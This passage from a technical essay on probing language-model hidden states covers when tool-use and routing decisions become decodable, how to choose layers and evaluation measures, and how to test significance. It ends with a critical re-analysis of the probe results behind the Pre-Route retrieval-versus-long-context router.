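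When the model reasoned first, the probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt. Scores were still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late. But by then the model may already have stated its decision in the reasoning, which their text-only classifier never saw. Giving that classifier the same text as the model would show how well it can score from the words alone.

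### Choices decoded before any reasoning

Probing before the model starts to reason avoids most of this problem, because the choice isn't yet in the text and isn't the next word. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probing two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, for the decision to call a tool. Their main benchmark, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples, each with a request and a list of tools. They took a second set of examples from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. They recorded the models' reasoning and final actions, then trained separate logistic probes to classify the decision as tool or no tool. They did this at about every fourth layer and at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the decision itself, and scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation.

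Before any reasoning, the best layer's AUROC was over 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 0.95 in three. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by thinking. It could also occur because the hidden states at those tokens mainly encode the next words of the reasoning. Later tokens can still attend to the earlier positions where the information was readable, so the dip doesn't show that the information is no longer available to the model.

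The early probe's predictions agreed with those of the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated probes would agree 51% of the time if each predicted "tool" for 57% of examples, which is the share of When2Call examples that call for a tool. The disagreements could be cases where reasoning changed the decision or where the early probe was wrong. The high early scores don't establish that the model has already decided. For instance, some When2Call examples may come with an empty list of tools, and a probe could do well on those by detecting that the list is empty.

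Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that early decoding works much better on some tasks than on others. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of two-way question, with 500 training and 500 test examples for each. The probe was a difference of means, taken at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and the label was the model's eventual answer. They shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. These are averages over the five models:

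| Task | Change in accuracy from reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | +9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues read this as a sign that models compute the answer before the reasoning unless they need the reasoning to reach it. Four tasks are weak evidence for that, and the pattern doesn't hold within the logic task, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) but also had the highest early AUROC (0.878).

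Larger models show a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B during their reasoning. On easy MMLU questions that mostly test recall, the probe could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text. They contrast this with what they call genuine reasoning on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. A probe placed before the reasoning is therefore most likely to find a choice that the model could have made without reasoning.

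### Picking the best of many probes

A sweep over layers and positions can easily produce 90 probes, and the highest of 90 scores is partly luck. With 200 test examples, half of each label, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 90 independent useless probes would average about 0.60. Real probes at neighboring layers make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but its size depends on the data:

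- *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the peak layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on separate data. Averaged within each task, the difference was 0.001 to 0.019.
- In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), choosing settings without access to the test data lowered AUROC by 0.005 for one model and raised it by 0.026 for another, compared with a fixed setting.
- *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on models of brain recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer that seemed to beat the output turned out to be worse once the choice of layer no longer depended on the test data.

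Di Cicco used nested cross-validation to avoid this problem. Each round set aside 20% of the tasks for testing and used five-fold cross-validation on the rest to compare eight layers and five values of *C*. It then refitted the best combination on the full 80% and scored it once on the test tasks. Over 50 rounds, layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times. The reported 0.881 is therefore the score of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than of any one layer. With more data, a single validation set serves the same purpose. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose each layer by validation accuracy and then reported that layer's accuracy on the test set.

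The position, like the layer, should be chosen on data separate from the test set. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* split its data carefully by question but reported the best AUROC out of five positions. Cox and colleagues report the layer that did best on their test examples, and Esakkiraja and colleagues chose theirs by a sweep and describe no separate selection data. Selection can't account for their main results, however. With 500 balanced test examples and a few dozen layers, the best of a set of uninformative probes would score about 0.55 by chance, and Cox and colleagues' lowest figure is 0.688. Esakkiraja and colleagues had several thousand When2Call examples and about ten layers to choose from, so chance could have raised their result even less. Selection matters more for finer claims, such as that one layer encodes a decision better than its neighbors. In *Architecture Determines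 Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on the paper's correlation measure, too little to show much about where the information is.

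## Measuring separability

Different measures can disagree about the same held-out predictions. Take an invented test of a probe for the ideal label, with 144 questions that played no part in its training. LC is the better option for 49 of them and RAG for 95. The confusion matrix counts each combination of label and prediction:

| | Probe predicts LC | Probe predicts RAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
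| Label LC | 25 | 24 | 49 |
| Label RAG | 28 | 67 | 95 |
| Total | 53 | 91 | 144 |

### Accuracy and the majority baseline

The probe's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, is (25 + 67)/144 = 0.639. The majority baseline always predicts RAG and scores 95/144 = 0.660, so the probe does worse than a rule that ignores the hidden state.

The predictions still carry information. The label is LC for 47% of the questions where the probe predicts LC, but for only 26% of those where it predicts RAG. If the predictions were useless, both figures would be near the overall share of 34%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because predicting LC improves accuracy only when the label is more likely to be LC than RAG, and 47% is just under half. A fairer baseline would predict LC for 53 questions chosen at random, and its accuracy would average 54%.

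Accuracy can also make a useless probe look good, as it does when most labels are ties that default to RAG.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy and F1 can both be inflated when one class is much larger than the other. F1 combines the share of LC questions that the probe finds with the share of its LC predictions that are correct. The probe's F1 is 2 × 25/(2 × 25 + 28 + 24) = 0.490. A rule that always predicts LC would score 0.508, so F1 also ranks an uninformative rule above the probe.

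### Balanced accuracy and MCC

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class. With LC as the positive class, TP = 25, FN = 24, TN = 67 and FP = 28, so

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right) = \frac{0.510+0.705}{2} = 0.608$$

Any rule that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the shares of the two labels. However, balanced accuracy doesn't measure how likely a prediction is to be right. If only 5% of questions had the label LC and the probe kept the same accuracy within each class, its balanced accuracy would still be 0.608, but only 8% of its LC predictions would be right.

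The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between label and prediction, with each coded as 0 or 1. To compute it, we divide TP·TN − FP·FN by the square root of the product of the table's two row totals and two column totals:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{25\times 67-28\times 24}{\sqrt{49\times 95\times 53\times 91}} = \frac{1003}{4738} = 0.21$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random predictions. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer it because it is high only if the classifier does well on both classes and both kinds of prediction are usually right. They also derive its relation to balanced accuracy:

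$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{\frac{\phi(1-\phi)}{\beta(1-\beta)}}\,(2\,\text{BA}-1)$$

Here φ is the share of labels that are LC, and β is the share of predictions that are LC. Because MCC depends on φ, a probe's MCC can change when only the dataset's mix of labels changes.

This makes fixed standards for MCC hard to apply. Cheng and colleagues scored their tool probes with MCC because their classes were unequal in size. They treat 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good and anything above as good to strong. A probe that gets 75% of each class right would have an MCC of 0.38 on Qwen3-8B's arithmetic labels, where 14% are "tool needed", and 0.50 on Llama-3.2-3B's, where 52% are.

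The mix of labels in a decision-probe dataset often depends on a choice such as how to treat ties, so balanced accuracy is safer for comparing results across datasets. MCC is more useful for judging predictions on one dataset. As Chicco and colleagues point out, no single number captures all the information in the confusion matrix, so it makes sense to publish its four counts as well.

### AUROC

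The confusion matrix records only whether each question's score, *w·h + b*, was above zero. AUROC uses the scores themselves. Written out over every pair of one LC and one RAG question, with half credit for ties, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{LC}}\,n_{\text{RAG}}}\sum_{i\in \text{LC}}\;\sum_{j\in \text{RAG}}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

The example has 49 × 95 = 4,655 pairs. In 1,675 of them (25 × 67), the LC question scored above zero and the RAG question below, which is the right order. In 672 (24 × 28), the order is reversed. The other 2,308 pairs have both scores on the same side of zero, and the matrix doesn't show their order. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.36 to 0.86. Counting each unknown pair as half right gives 0.608, which equals the balanced accuracy.

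AUROC does not depend on where the boundary lies. If a probe ranked every LC question above every RAG question but its offset *b* was far too high, it would predict LC every time and still have an AUROC of 1. That would be a serious fault in a working router, but it matters less in a test of whether the hidden states contain the information, since changing the offset would fix it. Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue that MCC should replace AUROC as the standard measure for two-class problems, but their case is stronger for deployed classifiers than for probes.

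### Margin and Fisher's ratio

Two older measures describe how far apart the classes are. The margin of an example is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side:

$$m_i = \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot h_i+b)}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{for LC}\\ -1 & \text{for RAG}\end{cases}$$

In the toy example with weights (1, −1), all four questions have a margin of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Doubling every hidden state would double the margins without making the classes easier to tell apart, so comparing layers by margin requires first putting their hidden states on a common scale. The smallest margin, which support vector machines maximize, can also depend on a single unusual example.

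Fisher's ratio divides the squared distance between the two classes' mean scores by the sum of their variances:

$$F = \frac{(m_{\text{LC}}-m_{\text{RAG}})^2}{s_{\text{LC}}^2+s_{\text{RAG}}^2}$$

Rescaling the hidden states doesn't change *F*. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC equals Φ(√*F*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two curves also have equal width, the confusion matrix implies *F* = 0.16 and an AUROC of about 0.66. But *F* depends only on means and variances, so it can be close to zero for two classes that a curved boundary would separate perfectly.

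Like accuracy, both measures mean little on the training examples, so the scores should come from held-out questions.

### Selectivity

Probes can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, by training probes to label each word's part of speech. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it fixed. If "the" drew the tag for verbs, every "the" in the training and test sentences counted as a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

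$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network and the linear probe had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the network was much better at memorizing. Cutting the network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such networks, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

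Control tasks need randomly labeled items that appear in both the training and test sets, as words do. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and reran its cross-validated probes. If each question appears only once, the random answers in the training set don't help a probe predict those in the test set, so even a probe with unlimited capacity would score about 25%, and selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance.

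For questions about novels, a better control would give each novel a random label and attach it to all of that novel's questions. If training and test questions come from the same novels, a high control score shows that the probe can recognize the novel. Holding out whole novels should reduce the control score to chance.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from the chain would succeed. Patching succeeded more often at early positions. One control gave all hidden states at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position information. A second control shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the second control, so their success can't come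 from position alone. Their average lead in AUROC was 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Control tasks can also show that a measure is too lenient. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, counted a probe as right if the correct word was among its top ten guesses. Probes scored above 0.82 at naming an object's color, but the control task showed that six of these results were false positives. The probes had relied on how often each answer occurs, and ten guesses cover most common colors.

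*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports the most extensive recent measurements of selectivity. It covers 25 models, from BERT to 8-billion-parameter models such as Llama 3.1, in six languages. Selectivity for inflection, such as past tense or plural, was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. Selectivity for the lexeme (the base word, such as "walk" for "walked") was close to zero, even though accuracy in the early layers was between 0.8 and 1.0. Li and Subramani conclude that the high lexeme accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations.

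Another explanation is that the control task is too similar to the real one. Predicting a lexeme means linking each word form to a label, and so does the control. If a hidden state stores the word's identity, a probe will do well on both tasks and selectivity will be near zero, even though the hidden state encodes the lexeme. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A high control score may therefore come from the hidden states as well as from the probe.

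### Usable information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against any restriction on the probe. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. Every probe's average log loss gives a lower bound on this amount, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They therefore see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a hidden state that encodes the answer.

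But mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it. Their alternative measures the information available to a chosen family of predictors, 𝒱:

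$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\big]$$

Here *f*[*h*](*Y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the true label, and *H*(*Y*) is the lowest log loss achievable without the hidden state. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes, it measures how much a linear probe can reduce the log loss. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a model processes its input, just as it increases when someone decrypts a message.

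In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They treat the choice of 𝒱 as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property, and don't consider mutual information the goal of probing. That seems right for a claim about linear separability, because a more powerful probe would test a different claim.

In the example, the labels have an entropy of 0.925 bits per question. Knowing the probe's prediction reduces this by 0.032 bits, or about 3%, to 0.893. This estimate of the reduction is slightly high because it uses frequencies from the test set itself. The probe's full probabilities could carry more information than its yes-or-no predictions.

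*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the version of this measure for a single example, which is negative when the input makes the prediction worse. Each LC question adds 0.47 bits if the probe gets it right and subtracts 0.37 if it gets it wrong. Each RAG question adds 0.16 bits or subtracts 0.32. The net gain over all 144 questions is 4.6 bits.

Log loss heavily penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, so a probe can score worse than guessing even when it has found usable information. One probe in *Cosine Misleads* chose the right answer out of four 66% of the time but had a held-out log loss of 1.307, using natural logarithms. Guessing from the answers' frequencies would have given a loss of 1.267, the entropy of the answers. A predictor that kept the probe's choices but always gave the chosen answer a probability of 66%, with the rest split equally, would have a loss of about 1.01.

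Hewitt and colleagues also extended the measure to ask what a hidden state adds to a baseline *B*, such as the length of the document. They train one probe on *B* and the hidden state together and another on *B* with a constant in place of the hidden state, then subtract:

$$\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Subtracting a baseline probe's score from a hidden-state probe's score would penalize the hidden state for lacking information that *B* already supplies.

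### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for how hard it is to find a good probe, which usable information does not. Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the hidden states and labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover all the labels.

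In the online code, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to compress the next block. With *K* classes and *S* blocks, the first of which has $n_1$ examples, the total is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i\in\text{block }j}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i\mid h_i)}$$

Here $p_{j-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first *j* − 1 blocks. The first block is uncompressed, but a probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits soon after. Sun and colleagues' tool-necessity probe would do well by this measure because it was already effective after 90 training tasks.

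The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{i}\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_i\mid h_i)}\Big]$$

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the length of the probe's description, and the second is the length of the labels' description given the probe.

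Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger network on ELMo's context-free word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 163. This description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten probe settings tested, although accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them. Description length was also more stable across random seeds, whereas accuracy was higher for ELMo's layer 1 than for layer 2 with one seed and lower with another.

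The measure has drawbacks for small decision datasets. The total grows with the number of examples, so it can't be compared directly between datasets. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which would be less than one question in a set of 480, so a small study would need larger blocks. The researcher still has to choose a type of probe. In the running example, the saving of 4.6 bits leaves out the bits needed to describe the probe, and a probe with thousands of weights could easily need more than that.

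These measures can rank the layers of the same model differently. For part of speech in ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1, but its selectivity was clearly higher on layer 2. Voita and Titov's description length was shorter for layer 1, at 85 kilobits against 103 for layer 2. Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.04 bits more usable information in layer 1 than in layer 2, but the difference fell to 0.02 bits when they counted only what each layer adds to the context-free word vectors. Anyone claiming that one layer encodes a decision better than another therefore needs to say which measure they used.

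### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

If a small neural network does much better than a linear probe on the same hidden states, some of the information probably requires a curved boundary. The plain version of the gap is the difference in accuracy. Li and Subramani use the difference in selectivity instead:

$$\text{Gap} = \text{Sel}_{\text{nonlinear}}-\text{Sel}_{\text{linear}}$$

In Li and Subramani's 2025 results, the gap was negative on average for both lexeme and inflection, at early, middle and late layers. For lexemes, the network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths, but its advantage was larger on the random labels. Li and Subramani conclude that the extra capacity mostly captures spurious correlations. A negative gap doesn't rule out nonlinear information in the hidden states, since the gap also depends on how well the network memorizes.

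Kim and Lee, also writing in 2025, report an average accuracy gap of only 0.58 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B was the one model with a large gap, which was widest on Chinese, at 8.5 points. They describe linear probes as 99.8% accurate on average, but the averages they list for individual models range from 85.5% to 96.2%. "Almost fully linearly separable" fairly describes most of their models, but not GPT-OSS-20B.

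The gap between linear and nonlinear probes also depends on the amount of training data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared the two on two datasets using macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. With 565 examples from one dataset, the nonlinear probe scored lower than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples from the other, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets have different labels, so size may not be the only reason, but a study with a few hundred examples can easily miss a small nonlinear component.

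When a neural network scores far below a linear probe, the network usually trained badly. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral's hidden states for mixed Hindi and English prompts had an AUROC of 0.893, while a neural network had 0.699. A network can approximate any linear boundary, so the difference must come from how the network was fitted.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines "probe gap" differently. Its linear measure applies the model's own output map to a middle layer instead of training a probe, so an ordinary linear probe can do well even when this gap is large.

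### How much 144 questions can show

With *n* independent test questions, an accuracy of *a* has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.639\times 0.361}{144}} = 0.040$$

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.56 to 0.72, and includes the majority baseline of 0.660. Halving its width would take four times as many questions. For balanced accuracy, the standard error is 0.043 and the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.69, so its lower end is just above the 0.5 expected from an uninformative rule. If several questions come from each document, the real uncertainty is larger, and resampling whole documents gives a better estimate of it.

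**Paired tests.** Two probes tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, and comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this overlap. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If the probes are equally accurate, either one is equally likely to be right on each of these questions.

Suppose a second probe gets 101 of the 144 questions right, nine more than the first. If the second probe alone is right on 12 questions and the first alone on 3, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.035. If the counts are 29 and 20, the difference in accuracy is the same but *p* is about 0.25. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two accuracies.

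The same test can compare the probe with the majority baseline, which always predicts RAG. They differ on the 53 questions where the probe predicts LC. The probe is right on 25 of these and the baseline on 28, which gives *p* = 0.78, so there is no evidence that either is more accurate. A paired test also requires the pairs to be independent. Kim and Lee ran paired t-tests across layers, but neighboring layers process the same sentences and make similar errors, so their *p* < 0.001 probably overstates the evidence.

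**Permutation tests.** To check whether the probe's predictions carry any information about the labels, we can keep the predictions fixed, shuffle the 144 labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels match at least as well as the real ones. By chance, 18 of the 53 LC predictions would match on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 25 or more would match about 1% of the time. The predictions therefore very likely carry some information about the labels, even though the probe doesn't beat the majority baseline on accuracy.

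A stricter version also shuffles the training labels and refits the probe each time. If the whole procedure is repeated for each shuffle, the test also accounts for choices such as the layer. If *k* of *B* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, *p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1). None of Sun and Kazakov's 500 shuffles came close to the real score, so *p* = 0.002.

A permutation test should shuffle the labels in a way that preserves any structure the probe could exploit even if the hidden states did not encode the property in question. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moved whole sequences of labels between inputs, which kept the link between label and position. On one task, the control probes scored 24%, the rate that position alone would give, while the real probes scored 100%. Passing a permutation test only rules out pure chance, since a probe that used document length would also pass.

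**Repeated splits.** One split into training and test questions may be lucky, so researchers often repeat the split and report the average. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the split, but it is easy to misuse. Suppose there are 480 questions and each of 50 splits tests on 144. The splits share most of their questions, so dividing the standard deviation by √50 makes the uncertainty look far too small. A standard correction multiplies the standard deviation by

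$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}} = \sqrt{0.02+\frac{144}{336}} = 0.67$$

instead of 0.14, which makes the interval almost five times as wide. More splits reduce the first term but not the second, and only new questions can do that.

### Which measure suits which claim

| Claim | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden states contain linearly readable information about the decision | AUROC or balanced accuracy | Permutation test |
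| The probe chooses correctly more often than a fixed rule | Accuracy against the majority baseline | McNemar's test |
| Both kinds of prediction are dependable on this dataset | MCC | The four counts |
| The classes are far apart relative to their spread | Fisher's ratio on held-out scores | How the hidden states were scaled |
| The probe isn't just memorizing inputs | Selectivity | What the control labels were attached to |
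| The hidden states reduce uncertainty about the decision | Usable information | The type of probe and its calibration |
| The decision is easier to learn from one layer than another | Description length | The code and block sizes |
| The information needs a curved boundary | Gap between nonlinear and linear probes | Number of training examples |

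## A worked reading: the probe for choosing between retrieval and long context

Chen and colleagues built a router called Pre-Route, which has a language model choose between RAG and LC before retrieving anything. They argue that language models already have the ability to make this choice well but don't normally use it, and that a suitable prompt brings it out. Half their evidence comes from linear probes and half from repeated sampling.

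### The structured prompt

The prompt contains the question and metadata such as the document's type, length and opening lines. It also states the type of question and whether the document fits in the answering model's input window. The router then has to write out six steps:

1. Identify the type of question and the type of document.
2. Judge whether the relevant information is in one place or scattered.
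3. Check whether the document fits in the window.
4. Decide whether a search for names or dates could find the answer, or whether the question needs synthesis.
5. Consider how well the answering model copes with long inputs.
6. Compare the efficiency of the two options.

The router reflects briefly, then names its choice. Under the prompt's decision rules, it should choose LC only if the document fits and the question needs material from across the document, and RAG if the two options seem equally good. Pre-Route chose LC for the question about why Stella "repeatedly" thinks her father will kill Miles. Chen and colleagues point to "repeatedly" as the clue that the evidence is spread over several scenes.

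They compared this prompt with two others that used the same metadata. One asked for the choice directly, and the other let the model reason freely first. They also made a distilled version of Qwen3-1.7B. Two larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote out the steps for training questions from LaRA, and they trained the small model to imitate only the examples whose decision matched the ideal label.

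### The probe table

The probes used "penultimate last token embeddings", which most likely means the last token's hidden state at the second-to-last layer. Their four targets were the ideal label (based on Qwen3-235B's answers), the model's own choice, the document type and the question type. LaRA has four question types. Location questions ask for a fact stated in one place, reasoning and comparison questions usually need more of the text, and hallucination questions test whether the model responds that the document has no answer.

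| Model | Prompt | Ideal label | Own choice | Document type | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Free reasoning | 0.3958 | 0.5764 | 0.3472 | 0.2639 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Direct | 0.5208 | 0.6389 | 0.3194 | 0.2500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Structured | 0.6250 | 0.7639 | 0.3330 | 0.4167 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | Structured | 0.6389 | 0.7986 | 0.3958 | 0.4097 |
| Qwen3-8B | Free reasoning | 0.4653 | 0.6944 | 0.3681 | 0.2500 |
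| Qwen3-8B | Direct | 0.5486 | 0.6597 | 0.2986 | 0.2569 |

Chen and colleagues consider the ideal label the most important target. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rises from 0.396 with free reasoning to 0.521 with the direct prompt and 0.625 with the structured one, and distillation brings it to 0.639. The first three figures come from the same model with the same weights and metadata, so the differences should come from the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B with the structured prompt also beats Qwen3-8B with the direct prompt, which suggests that the prompt matters more than model size. The model's own choice also becomes easier to decode. Document and question type are hard to decode throughout, so the probe doesn't seem to succeed just by recognizing these categories.

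As safeguards, Chen and colleagues finalized the prompt on LaRA's training questions and froze the prompts and models before running the probes. They conclude that "optimal routing boundaries are already encoded in the representation space".

### 144 test questions

Chen and colleagues don't give the number of questions in the probe's test set, but it was probably 144. Of the 24 accuracies in the table, 23 are multiples of 1/144, rounded to four decimals. For example, 0.7986 is 115/144. The exception, 0.3330, is probably a misprint for 0.3333, which is 48/144. A test set of 288 would also fit, but only if all 23 counts of correct answers happened to be even. LaRA's test split has 478 questions, and 30% of 478 is 143.4, which common software rounds up to 144. Chen and colleagues therefore probably tested the probes on 144 of these questions and trained them on the other 334.

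In these terms, the four ideal-label results for Qwen3-1.7B are 57, 75, 90 and 92 correct answers. The gain from distillation is two questions.

The structured prompt leads the direct one by 15 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, that is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. But both prompts were presumably tested on the same questions, so a paired test would be better. Its result depends on how often the two probes disagreed. The difference would be significant if they disagreed on fewer than about 50 questions, but not if they disagreed on about 71, the number expected if their errors were independent.

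The comparison between prompt and size is weaker. Qwen3-1.7B with the structured prompt leads Qwen3-8B with the direct prompt by 11 questions, or 1.3 standard errors. The table has no row for Qwen3-8B with the structured prompt. When the two models had the same prompt, the larger one did better both times, by 4 and 10 questions.

The gap between the structured prompt and free reasoning is much larger, at 33 questions or about 4 standard errors. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance, but the free-reasoning score is so low that it needs its own explanation.

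### Scores that need no hidden states

The ideal label is RAG for most questions, so the probe needs to outperform a router that always picks RAG. The figures below are for LaRA with Qwen3-235B as the answering model, except the random forest's, which is an average over three answering models.

| Method | Agreement with the ideal label |
|---|---|
| Always RAG, labels from answers without reasoning | 0.66 |
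| Always RAG, labels from answers with reasoning | 0.60 |
| Random forest on metadata | 0.641 |
| Probe, structured prompt | 0.625 |
| Probe, structured prompt, distilled model | 0.639 |
| Written choice of Qwen3-1.7B, structured prompt | 0.53–0.54 |
| Written choice of the distilled model | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues don't say whether the probe's labels came from answers with or without reasoning. The best probe got 92 of 144 questions right. On 144 questions with the same mix of labels, always picking RAG would get about 95 right if the labels came from answers with reasoning, and about 86 if they came from answers without it.

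The probe may still have found something, but its accuracy can't show whether it did. The invented confusion matrix used earlier to compare measures also had 92 correct predictions and 95 RAG labels, and its predictions carried information. A probe that predicted LC for only nine questions, and was right on three of them, would also get 92 correct. But its predictions would carry no information, because a third of its LC predictions would be correct, the same as the share of LC among all the labels.

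Each hidden state in Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labels on the 334 training questions. If the hidden states held no information about the label, the probe would probably assign test labels at random, in about the same proportions as the training labels. It would then be right 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time, or 52% with the other set of labels. Both direct-prompt scores are close to these baselines. The structured prompt's 0.625 is 1.8 standard errors above the 55% baseline, or 2.5 above the 52% one, which is modest evidence that those hidden states contain some information about the ideal label.

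All of this assumes that the 144 questions have the same mix of labels as the full test split, but Chen and colleagues don't report the mix. If they had balanced the two classes, always picking RAG would score 0.50, and the best probe would be more than three standard errors above that. But they don't mention balancing, and taking 30% of the whole split is enough to explain the number 144.

The random forest, a vote among decision trees, used only the lengths of the document and question, their types, and the difficulty level. Chen and colleagues take its score of 0.641 as evidence that metadata is useful. But for the same three answering models, always picking RAG would average between 0.63 and 0.67, so the forest doesn't clearly beat a constant rule either.

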